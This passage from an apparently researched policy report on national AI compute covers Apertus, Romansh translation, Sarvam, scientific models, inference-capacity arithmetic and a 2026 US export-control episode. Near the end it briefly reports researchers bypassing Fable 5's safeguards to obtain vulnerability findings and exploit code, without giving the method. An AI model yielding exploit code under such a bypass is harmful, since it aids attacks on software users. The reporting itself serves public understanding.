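Apertus has done less well as a general model. Ibrahim quotes an Artificialy engineer's estimate that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. Version 1.5 improved a lot. The larger model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 27.8 to 52.9 percent, but Google's open-weight Gemma 4, with fewer than half the parameters, scored 78.7. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus 1.5 in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest in its OpenAI family. Apertus still trailed commercial models on the measure Liip cares about most, whether the sources support every part of an answer, and Liip has not used it for clients.

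Part of this gap comes from the project's rules. The developers use only openly available data and leave out websites whose owners have opted out of AI crawling, even if they opted out after the text had been collected. These rules matter to some users. AI Singapore, which adapts models to South-East Asian languages, chose Apertus as one of its base models because it could see exactly what had gone into it.

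The best result for a narrow language model comes from a much smaller project. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four official languages, has 40,000 to 60,000 speakers and six written varieties, and speakers of one often can't understand another. General models read all six well but mix them up when they write. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a translation model from Meta with only 1.3 billion parameters. To create sentence pairs for training, they collected 140 million tokens of genuine Romansh and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translate them into German. Using Gemini for all their experiments cost about $2,400.

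The researchers measured translation into Romansh with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. Their model averaged 42.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 32.7. In Sutsilvan, the variety with the fewest speakers, the scores were 40.5 and 17.3. Native speakers who rated the translations blind also found the small model's more fluent. Gemini was better at translating Romansh into German.

India's Sarvam AI worked on a larger scale, training models with 30 and 105 billion parameters from scratch on chips provided by the government's IndiaAI Mission. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) puts the larger model's active parameters at about 10 billion, and Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports 12 trillion training tokens for it. These figures imply about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a ninth of what Apertus took. Nvidia says the training scaled to more than 4,096 H100s.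 At the speed SK Telecom got from each of its chips, 4,096 could finish the larger model's run in about a week. The IndiaAI Mission had 38,000 GPUs in early 2026, all from American suppliers, according to Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026).

Sarvam tested its models on 110 prompts translated into 22 Indian languages, each written both in its own script and in the Latin letters that people often use in text messages. Google's Gemini 3 judged the answers, and the larger model won 90 percent of its comparisons. Sarvam chose the prompts, the competing models and the judge, so the real advantage may be smaller. Even the company's own figures are mixed on general tasks. The larger model beat Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, 88.3 to 70.5 in competition mathematics but lost 45.0 to 66.6 at fixing bugs in real software. Artificial Analysis, which tests models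 independently, gave the two Sarvam models 18 and 12 points on its general index. The company's previous model, a version of the French Mistral Small, had scored 8.

Sarvam also designed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, for Indian scripts. Tokenisers built mainly for English break Indian words into many pieces, and the model uses more computing to read or write each extra piece. If hundreds of millions of Indians come to use models in their own languages, the tokeniser could save the country more computing over the years than training used. Joshi reports that the models already help rural patients get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp.

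### Weather and genomes

Scientific models can need much less computing power to train than national chatbots. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, trained its AIFS model (Lang et al., *AIFS*, 2024) on decades of past weather in about a week with 64 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Even if the chips had run at their theoretical peak all week, they would have done only about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 percent of the total used to train A.X K1. The centre put AIFS into daily operation in February 2025 and reported that it beat the best physics-based models by up to 20 percent on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks.

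Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, is among the narrow models that took the most computing power to train. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2025) describes training its 40 billion parameters on about 9 trillion letters of genetic code. This took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the same as A.X K1. In tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 told harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones with more than 90 percent accuracy. The institute used over 2,000 H100s in a commercial cloud for several months.

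On the 24,000-chip public machine from the last section, training Evo 2 would take less than three days at 40 percent of peak, and training AIFS would take minutes. A national research machine can therefore train many scientific models in the time it would need for one attempt at training a frontier model.

### What governments are building

Most governments with a model project start from weights that someone else trained. CNAS's index lists about 63 model projects, of which 21, or a third, train from scratch. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts the share at about 40 percent, and the difference may lie in how CNAS treats projects that both train from scratch and build on existing weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that of the 50 language-model projects recorded by January 2026, 17 trained from scratch, 19 built on an open-weight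 base, 4 did both and 10 had not disclosed their approach.

About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese open-weight models have trillions. Of the 25 projects that disclose a base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. Mistral's models and Google's Gemma are tied for second. American models make up three-fifths of all the foreign base models. Only one project used Alibaba's Qwen before 2025, but it is now used in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

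Industrial models are newer. CNAS lists a shipbuilding model in South Korea, a financial one in Taiwan and a Turkish programme for health and finance. It is too early to say how well they work, but unlike most national chatbots, they have data that no foreign developer could collect from the web.

### Does narrow training need chips at home?

The case for narrow training as a strategic use of compute has four premises:

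1. The data cannot leave the country.
2. No foreign supplier serves the need.
3. The resulting model performs well enough to be useful.
4. Training it requires compute at home.

Either of the first two would be enough reason to build a model, but the model can justify a national stock of chips only if the third and fourth are both true.

Most of Ticino's secrets are in the documents that employees want translated, which the model processes only after training, so the canton is a weaker example of the first premise than it seems. It needs chips at home for inference. Even the ban on sending documents abroad is not absolute, since employees may use online tools such as DeepL if they follow the data protection rules, which can mean removing personal details by hand. The local model mainly saves them that work. Other projects' training data was even less sensitive. Apertus was trained on open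 data, AIFS was trained on weather records that researchers everywhere use, and the Romansh team sent its text to Google. The premise is much stronger for a health service that wants to train a model on patient records, or a shipyard with decades of its own designs.

Romansh is the best evidence for the second premise. Sutsilvan accounts for about 3 percent of Romansh speakers, fewer than 2,000 people, and no large company has much reason to support it well. Companies have more reason to support Italian, German and French, and Ticino already had a working tool based on a Mistral model before it switched. In weather forecasting, foreign competition is strong. Google DeepMind trained its GenCast model in five days on 32 TPUs, and *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price and colleagues, 2024) found that it beat the European centre's leading ensemble forecast on 97 percent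 of 1,320 measures. European states therefore don't lack suppliers of weather models, though they can still have good reasons to run their own.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the task. A translation tool that is right nearly all the time is useful even if the same model is poor at mathematics, and an employee can correct its mistakes. Liip's city chatbot answers the public directly, so an unsupported claim does more harm. Artificialy finds that Apertus 1.5 is not yet as good as other open-weight models at agentic work. As offices come to expect that kind of help, a model that is good enough today may no longer meet their needs.

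For most fine-tuning, the fourth premise does not justify a national stock of computing power, because a canton can fine-tune a model on the few machines it needs anyway to run it. Training from scratch takes thousands of chips, but those runs mostly use public data, which could just as well go to a data centre in Norway or Texas. The reason for keeping the work at home is therefore weaker for large training runs than for small fine-tuning jobs.

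The premises are most likely to all hold for continued pretraining on confidential data. A health service might have 100 billion tokens of doctors' notes and want a 70-billion-parameter model to learn from them. That would take 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 175 H100s running for a week at 40 percent of peak. Few hospitals own that many, so a shared national machine would be useful, but a modest one would be enough. Even ten such projects a year would occupy about 175 chips for only ten weeks if run one after another, or about 1,750 chips for one week if run all at once.

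### General models catch up

A specialised model can lose its lead when the next general model comes out. Apertus has never had such a lead on knowledge of Switzerland. Its developers compiled a set of questions about the country, SwitzerlandQA, and Xu and colleagues report scores on it.

| Model | Parameters | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | 67.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 69.8 |
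| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 70 billion | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 74.3 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 31 billion | 77.8 |

Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, nine months before the first Apertus model. A Swiss public body that wanted the best model for Swiss facts, and did not care how the developers had obtained their data, would have done better to download an American or Chinese one. The web contains many facts about rich countries, and a model trained on more of the web learns more of them, even if its developer does not seek them out.

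Writing in a rare language has proved harder for general models to learn without specialised training. Google's newer Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 28.9 on translation into Romansh, compared with 24.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42.6 for the small specialised model. It did improve on Gemini 3 Pro in translating out of Romansh, where general models were already ahead. Narrow models thus seem to keep their lead longest where good examples are scarce and users need exact output in a form that general models confuse with something else. However, one language with six varieties is weak evidence for a general rule, and Google could probably close the gap by training on the same text, much of which the researchers have published.

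Defenders of narrow training can also reply that a state can replace its old model by fine-tuning the new general one on the same examples, at little cost. The Romansh text has already been used twice in this way. After the Apertus developers used training material from the translation project, human ratings of the model's translations from German into Sursilvan, the largest Romansh variety, rose from 51.8 to 77.1 out of 100, according to persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026). The organisation that promotes Romansh credits its material for the progress, although version 1.5 also improved in many other ways. If the data outlast the models, governments are spending in the wrong place, since CNAS classes 80 percent of the new projects in the first half of 2026 as infrastructure and only 5 percent as data.

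This reply assumes that good open-weight models will keep appearing. Chavez doubts that governments can count on this, because Meta has kept its Muse Spark model closed and Alibaba is moving in the same direction with Qwen. *Against Comparative Advantage* (2026), an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues that middle powers should therefore build their own base models, which companies and security agencies could use with private data to develop specialised systems. Apertus already serves as such a base on a small scale. Its community lead knows of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 derived versions, and researchers at EPFL have used it as one base for a set of medical models. But a national base model is so far a precaution against a future shortage, because Google, Nvidia and several Chinese developers were still releasing strong open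 weights in 2026, and nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded.

### Renting instead of owning

A state could also rent the chips for the few weeks it needs them. A scientific institute trained Evo 2, a large specialised model, without owning a machine. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the health service's run on patient records would cost about $60,000, and the fine-tuning pass for a translation model would cost under $20. A government that buys thousands of accelerators for such jobs would need a great deal of other work for them.

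If the data must stay in the country, the government can rent computing power from a data centre within its borders. This addresses most confidentiality concerns without public ownership, though a foreign operator may still have to obey its own government. Location hardly matters for public data in ordinary times.

Owners of national machines have two better arguments. The first is that a state may be unable to buy or rent chips when it wants them. SATW considers Switzerland lucky to have bought its own before Washington restricted exports. The second is that such projects train people. Few students anywhere get to work on a modern large model, as students at ETH Zurich and EPFL could, and the engineers who got 4,096 GPUs to run reliably for months now know how to do it again. People can also learn on rented machines, but a cloud company would have fixed the driver and kernel problems for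 them.

A country that owns its computers must still choose how to divide their capacity among projects. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and its community lead acknowledges that not everyone agrees with this allocation.

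## Inference capacity: what it takes to run strong models at home

A country needs chips to run a model, whether it trained the model or downloaded it. The number of chips depends on the size of the model, the length of the prompts and answers, and how long users are willing to wait.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 is an example of a model that is demanding to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

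### How a model serves a request

Before the first request, the operator copies the weights from disk into the chips' memory, where they stay. If the model is too large for one chip, the operator splits it across several. The cloud company Hyperstack had Kimi K3 answering requests on 32 H100s eleven minutes after starting the software.

The model then processes the prompt, a step engineers call prefill. The chips can work on many of the prompt's tokens in parallel, so their arithmetic speed determines how long this step takes. They save intermediate results for these tokens in a cache so they don't have to process the whole prompt again for every word of the answer.

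In the next step, decoding, the model produces the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips cannot work on them all at once and must read the active weights from memory again for every token. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's active weights take up 52 gigabytes. Sixteen H200s can together read about 77 terabytes a second, enough for at most 1,500 tokens. Their processors could do the arithmetic for about 77,000 tokens in the same second, so with only one user they would be idle at least 98 percent of the time.

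Actual speeds are lower still, because the chips also lose time starting each small step of the calculation and waiting for one another. *InferenceX Articles*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs public tests of AI chips, describes a test of the Chinese model GLM-5 on eight Nvidia B200s. If memory speed were the only limit, the chips could have generated about 1,500 tokens a second with the model in 8-bit form, but even software written specifically to serve a single user reached only about 500.

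Operators put the idle processors to work by batching, which means serving many users at once. The chips fetch a weight from memory and apply it to every user's next token before fetching another. According to SemiAnalysis, larger batches cost less per user but serve each user more slowly. Its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives measurements for a model with 37 billion active parameters. Each chip handled 1,388 tokens a second, counting both prompts and answers, when every user received 30 tokens a second, but only 249 when every user received 100.

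Batching saves less in a mixture of experts, because different users' tokens need different parts of the model. Kimi K3 sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts. If the choice were random, a batch of 64 users would need about two thirds of the experts at each step, so the chips would have to read most of the model rather than just 52 gigabytes. Large operators get around this by spreading the experts over dozens of chips and sending each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Each chip then reads only a few experts and uses them for many users. With this method, vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, generates 2,200 tokens a second per H200 for DeepSeek's models, according to its developers. Software improvements alone raised that figure from about 1,500.

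Long prompts can delay other users' answers on the same server. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a small provider's account of its first week with the model, describes pauses of up to 22 seconds between tokens on one server. Umans cut the longest pause to 1.26 seconds by processing prompts in smaller pieces while generating answers. It eventually used separate servers for prompt processing and answer generation, as many large operators do.

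### Why older chips can serve and sites can be small

In training, the chips process thousands of tokens at once, because the whole text is known in advance. They use each weight many times after fetching it from memory, so arithmetic speed matters most. In decoding, memory size determines how many users a set of chips can serve at once, and memory speed largely determines how fast those users get their answers.

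The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and counts as one H100-equivalent, but it has more memory (141 gigabytes to the H100's 80), and that memory is faster. The cloud company Verda therefore expects the two chips to take about as long to produce the first token of an answer, but the H200 to produce later tokens faster. In SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek R1, the H200 peaked at 2,965 tokens a second, more than twice the H100's peak of 1,376 reported in SemiAnalysis's *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*.

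A chip that is poor for training can therefore be good for inference. Leicht's examples are the older A100 and the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. It reads long prompts slowly, but Moonshot's published code for part of Kimi K3 speeds up this step on the H20 by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2, according to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026). Kimi K3 can also run on chips from other companies. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to another open-source serving program, includes instructions for Huawei's Ascend chips, although these do not yet support tool use, which agents need.

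Old chips cost more per token, especially if users want fast answers. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.59 on the H100 and $0.082 on Nvidia's newer GB200 when each user gets 54 tokens a second. The H100 is therefore about 7 times as expensive at that speed, and it is 20 times as expensive at 100 tokens a second. The exact ratios are unreliable, since SemiAnalysis's own page on the H100 gives $4.38 at close to 54 tokens a second, presumably with different software settings. A government that already owns old chips can still use them for non-urgent work, such as summarising archives overnight.

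Inference is also easier to spread across a country than training. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results at least every few seconds. Copies of a finished model can run independently, one in the capital and another in a provincial hospital. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates training as hard to move and inference as somewhat easier, because operators can replicate a model but need to keep it fairly close to its users. Distance matters little for text, since a 1,000-token answer at 45 tokens a second takes 22 seconds and a round trip across the Atlantic adds about a tenth of a second. It matters more for controlling fast machines, which usually requires a much smaller model than Kimi K3.

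However, all the chips that hold one copy of a model need fast links between them, so each site must be large enough to hold a full copy. A site with eight H200s could not run Kimi K3 at all. Larger groups of chips also work more efficiently. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, so a country that spreads its chips over many small sites gives up some output in return for resilience.

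### Ten thousand chips running Kimi K3

A government that used 10,000 H200s only to run Kimi K3 could hold 625 copies of the model at 16 chips per copy, the setup in SGLang's guide. Moonshot stores the model's 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each, except for some parts kept at higher precision, so the download is 1.56 terabytes. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least twelve chips. Using 16 chips, or two standard servers, leaves about 700 gigabytes for users' caches and everything else. The government could hold 312 copies with SGLang's high-throughput layout of 32 chips, or 156 with the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends.

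Direct tests of Kimi K3 on the H200 don't help much in estimating the output. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200* lists 35 tested configurations but no throughput at speeds of at least 30 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* reports 70 tokens a second per chip, but with only about one user at a time.

Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, is the closest model with good measurements. SemiAnalysis found that each H200 handled 821 tokens a second, counting both prompts and answers, when every user received 45 tokens a second. Prompts were about 8,000 tokens long and answers about 1,000, so output made up a ninth of the total, or 91 tokens a second. In a separate vLLM test with longer answers, a related model, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, reached 87 output tokens a second per H200.

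Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and K2.6 has 32 billion, so each token takes about 3.25 times as much arithmetic and a similar multiple of memory traffic. Dividing by 3.25 gives 253 tokens a second per chip, of which 28 are output. The rest of the calculation is simple:

output per day ≈ 10,000 chips × 28 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 24 billion tokens

That is about 490 tokens, or one page of text, per person per day in a country of 50 million people. The stock could generate about 6,200 answers at once at 45 tokens a second each, with ten answers running on each copy of the model.

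| Assumption | Output tokens per day | Per inhabitant | Answers in progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on H200s, 45 tokens a second per user | 24 billion | 490 | 6,200 |
| Faster answers, 77 a second | 16 billion | 310 | 2,400 |
| Slower answers, 23 a second | 32 billion | 630 | 16,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 instead of K3, 45 a second | 79 billion | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 10,000 B200s, 23 a second | 20 billion | 400 | 10,000 |
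| Kimi K3 on 10,000 B300s, about 35 a second | 60 billion | 1,200 | 20,000 |

The last two rows scale up Umans' measurements of Kimi K3 itself, and they suggest that the first row is optimistic. The B200 is a newer chip than the H200 and handled almost twice as many tokens with K2.6. If the same ratio holds for Kimi K3, Umans' result implies only about 10 billion tokens a day for the H200s. Lambda, another cloud company, got even less from its B200s, about 19 output tokens a second per chip. But both companies were using software that was new to the model, and later versions could do much better. In NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*, software improvements roughly tripled each chip's throughput. A range of 10 to 30 billion tokens a day seems reasonable for the H200s if people use them around the clock.

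The number of agents is harder to estimate than the number of answers. An agent that writes software spends part of its time waiting for tests to run, and the chips can serve another agent while it waits. They must still store the first agent's cache, ideally in their own memory. On 16 B200s, Umans' best layout for capacity had room for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each. Sixteen H200s have less than half as much memory left after loading the weights, so they might hold 70. The whole stock could then keep more than 40,000 agents open if each wrote only about a seventh of the time. The choice of software also matters, since another layout on the same 16 B200s could safely handle only two agent sessions at once.

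Governments could advertise much larger numbers for a similar machine. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* gives 3,976 tokens a second per B200 on recorded coding sessions, or 3.4 trillion a day for 10,000 chips. That is about 170 times the B200 output in the table. Newer software and larger groups of chips explain some of the difference, but most of it comes from counting input tokens that the chips read from a cache. A coding agent resends its long history, typically 140,000 tokens, with every step, and reading nearly all of it from the cache takes little computation compared with processing it again.

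The highest output figures come from short prompts and very large batches. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second from a server with eight H100s, or about 2,800 per chip. That per-chip rate is 25 times what SemiAnalysis measured on the newer H200 for DeepSeek R1 at 50 tokens a second per user. A ministry can hope for speeds closer to LMSYS's if it wants to classify millions of short forms overnight, but not if it wants to give its lawyers an assistant that reads long files.

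### How much inference a country needs

How much inference compute a country should have depends on demand, but little seems to be known about that demand. In 2025 Leicht saw no prominent estimates of inference needs behind the middle powers' building plans, and no government trying to keep up with its country's total demand. In the Tony Blair Institute paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), Song, Tsukioka and colleagues advise governments to work out which uses must run at home and how much compute these would take.

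By a rough calculation, the 10,000 chips could not run all of the country's inference if even one in ten of its 50 million inhabitants asked for ten answers a day of 500 tokens each. Those answers would total 25 billion output tokens a day, slightly more than the chips could produce. People also tend to ask at the same times of day. If half the requests arrived within six hours, the country would need about 20,000 chips, many of which would be idle at night.

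Agents need far more computing power. If a million office workers each had an agent that wrote for half the working day, an average of 500,000 agents would be writing at once. That would take about 800,000 H200s, two and a half times the estimated British stock. Either using B300s or running Kimi K2.6 on the H200s would reduce this to about 250,000 chips. Few countries have this many agents at work in 2026, but a government that promises to meet all domestic demand has to plan for them.

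Commercial traffic gives a similar impression. Umans, a small, self-funded provider, processes a trillion tokens a week across all its models, or 143 billion a day. That is about two thirds of what the 10,000 H200s would handle if prompts are included. Much of Umans's traffic probably comes from caches, so the comparison overstates how much computing it does, but it is only one minor provider. Even Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions in July 2026 because it ran short of chips, according to a headline that accompanies 吕's report.

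Specialised inference is easier to plan because the government can count the tasks. A health service might want to summarise 100,000 patient files a day without sending them abroad. If each file requires reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000, the service would need to generate 100 million output tokens a day, which is about what 41 H200s can produce. Three copies of Kimi K3, on 48 chips in total, would be enough if the work could run day and night. If doctors needed all the summaries within eight hours, the service would need 128 chips, and a full reserve at a second site would double that to 256.

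A smaller model would often be enough. Translation in Ticino, for example, runs on an 8-billion-parameter model that fits easily on one chip. The 10,000-chip stock is therefore more than enough for a list of sensitive and critical services, but far too small for a whole economy. Song and colleagues also think countries need some domestic capacity for services such as health care and national security, but governments often overstate how much they need.

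### Buying better answers with more inference

The number of useful answers a computing stock can produce depends on how many tokens each answer takes, and a model can often do better by writing more. Reasoning models such as Kimi K3 work through a problem in text before they answer, and users can set K3's effort to low, high or maximum. Other methods have the model try a problem several times and pick the best attempt, or let it search documents, run programs and revise its work.

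Moonshot's own results show how much such methods can add. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Kimi K3 scored 43.5 percent without tools and 56.0 percent with them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3 percent without tools and 63.0 percent with them, so Kimi K3 came out ahead only when it had tools and Fable 5 did not. On ZeroBench, a test of difficult questions about images, both models scored 23 percent without tools. When they could write and run Python programs, Kimi K3 scored 41 percent and Fable 5 scored 46 percent. Tools provide information and exact calculation as well as more time to work, so not all of these gains come from compute.

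Extra inference thus helps a weaker model catch up with a stronger one that is used sparingly, but it helps much less when the stronger model gets just as much inference. All these scores come from runs at or near maximum effort, and Kimi K3 still trailed on some tests. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 23.4 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for Fable 5 and 32.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

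The arithmetic of repeated attempts shows where the limit lies. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At its one-in-ten success rate in the simulated network attack described earlier, Kimi K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success, while the strongest closed models would need two or three. A state with enough chips could run the extra attempts. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on the Chrome flaws, and if its chance of doing so is zero or close to it, no realistic number of attempts will help. Repetition also requires a way to recognise success. That is possible for software, which a program can test, but not for a hundred different forecasts of next year's inflation, which nobody can check until next year.

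Reasoning sharply reduces the number of answers a national stock of chips can provide. If Kimi K3 wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each 500-token answer, the 10,000 H200s could provide 2.3 million answers a day instead of 48 million. The five million people in the earlier example would each get fewer than one answer every two days. A government with a fixed stock therefore has to decide whose questions get the most reasoning, whereas commercial providers leave that largely to prices.

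### Reinforcement learning uses the same chips

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to separate training chips from inference chips, because during training the model generates attempts at tasks through ordinary inference, with the same memory demands.

Inference can take as much chip time as learning, or more, even though writing a token takes only a third as many operations as learning from it, because chips are much less efficient at writing. In the Kimi K3 example, each H200 does useful work at only about 5 percent of its 16-bit peak, and in vLLM's record with DeepSeek the figure is about 16 percent. SK Telecom reached 30 percent in training. If writing runs at 10 percent of the peak and learning at 30, the two take equal time on the same chips. If the developer then discards half of the attempts because they teach the model nothing, writing takes two thirds of the total time.

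A country that bought its chips to run models for the public could use them for reinforcement learning when demand is low, for example to make an open-weight model better at the country's legal procedures or industrial software. It could also split the work of generating the training text among several sites. The training site would periodically send out new weights, and the others would send back text. A full copy of Kimi K3 takes about 21 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits a second, so the distant sites would have to use slightly outdated weights. Some of the necessary software is public, including AgentEnv, which Moonshot developed with KVCache.ai and released along with K3's weights. AgentEnv gives agents isolated practice environments during training.

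The learning step in reinforcement learning still needs a training cluster. A common method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter while it adjusts the weights. For all of Kimi K3, that is 45 terabytes, or about 320 H200s excluding working space, compared with 16 H200s to serve the model. Developers can reduce this by adjusting only a small part of the weights. A country also needs many tasks with reliable scoring, which more chips do not provide. Reinforcement learning therefore allows a country to do more narrow training with its inference chips, but it does not bring frontier training within reach, because frontier developers are using the same method on far more chips.

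### Can a country stockpile AI output?

Leicht claims that a country cannot stockpile AI output. This is true of answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. For example, an emergency service cannot process tonight's calls in advance, and a bank cannot assess a payment before a customer makes it.

Much other output remains useful when the model that produced it is unavailable, such as a translation of a country's laws or a program for its tax office. A government can also prepare answers to common questions about pensions or passports. This material becomes outdated as laws and software change, but that takes months. Some work can also wait. Cruzes describes batch analysis as tolerant of delay, and a research institute that loses its model for a week will mostly finish a week later. For these uses, the harm grows with the length of the interruption.

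Operators can do part of the work of answering in advance and store the results. Umans' servers took 151 seconds to start answering a prompt of about a million tokens, but only two seconds to start answering a follow-up question in the same session, because they had kept the processed prompt. A health service could store its processed medical guidelines in the same way and need fewer chips. But the stored results work only with the model that produced them, and the chips still have to generate each answer.

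A state can also store the means of producing answers. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on an ordinary hard disk, and a downloaded model keeps running if a foreign supplier withdraws its own. AI is more like electricity than gas in this respect, because grid operators store little electricity and rely on reserve power stations and on customers who agree to use less in an emergency. Idle accelerators are an expensive reserve, but a government could take over chips that normally do less urgent work. Judging by Hyperstack's eleven minutes, the switch could be quick if the weights and software were already in place. Without such preparation it would take longer. Umans, whose engineers already ran other large models, needed most of a day to put Kimi K3 online and six days to make it generally available.

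Rationing can increase the reserve's output further. SemiAnalysis measured 1,074 tokens a second per H200 with Kimi K2.6 at 23 tokens a second per user. If the government in the example switched from Kimi K3 to K2.6 at this slower speed, its 10,000 chips would produce about 100 billion output tokens a day, four times as many as before. They could generate about 52,000 answers at once instead of 6,200. Users would wait longer and get worse answers to hard questions, but most routine services could continue on a quarter of the chips they normally use. The emergency service and the bank would still need chips that were already running their models when the interruption began.

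## Domestic inference as insurance against losing foreign models

In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two of the strongest American models, and their developer, Anthropic, switched them off for everyone. Users abroad regained access to the publicly available model after 19 days. This showed that a state can lose a foreign model overnight, but domestic chips would have helped very little.

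### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who use it to find and repair software flaws. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about the two models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed online, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable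 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

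Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners everywhere. Rozenshtein calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. American officials had long held that using software remotely is a service, not an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to change that. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain, because someone who prompts a model never sees its weights or code. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving the legal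 question unsettled.

Members of Congress from both parties had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for his evidence and criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that in July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law required no such review. The Commerce Department alone could therefore cut off every ally's access to a model within hours.

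Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations and their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", as Axios reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organisations were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government expanded early access to future models. It was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

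OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. It limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### What users abroad lost and kept

Fortune (2026) reports that the British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable 5. But the model had been public for only three days, so few of them can have built essential services on it. They could also go back to what they had used the week before. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) told clients two days after the order that Claude Opus 4.8 was unaffected, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also available. For 19 days, most customers lost only the advantage that Fable 5 had over the next best closed model.

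Security teams that used Mythos 5 had fewer alternatives. Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Within a week, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries called for an end to the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

A national stock of chips running an open-weight model would have added little for either group. Opus 4.8 was probably better than any model a government could download in June, and customers could switch to it without owning any chips. The location of the chips made no difference either, because the order applied to foreign users wherever the model ran. Anthropic also had to withdraw Fable 5 from the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

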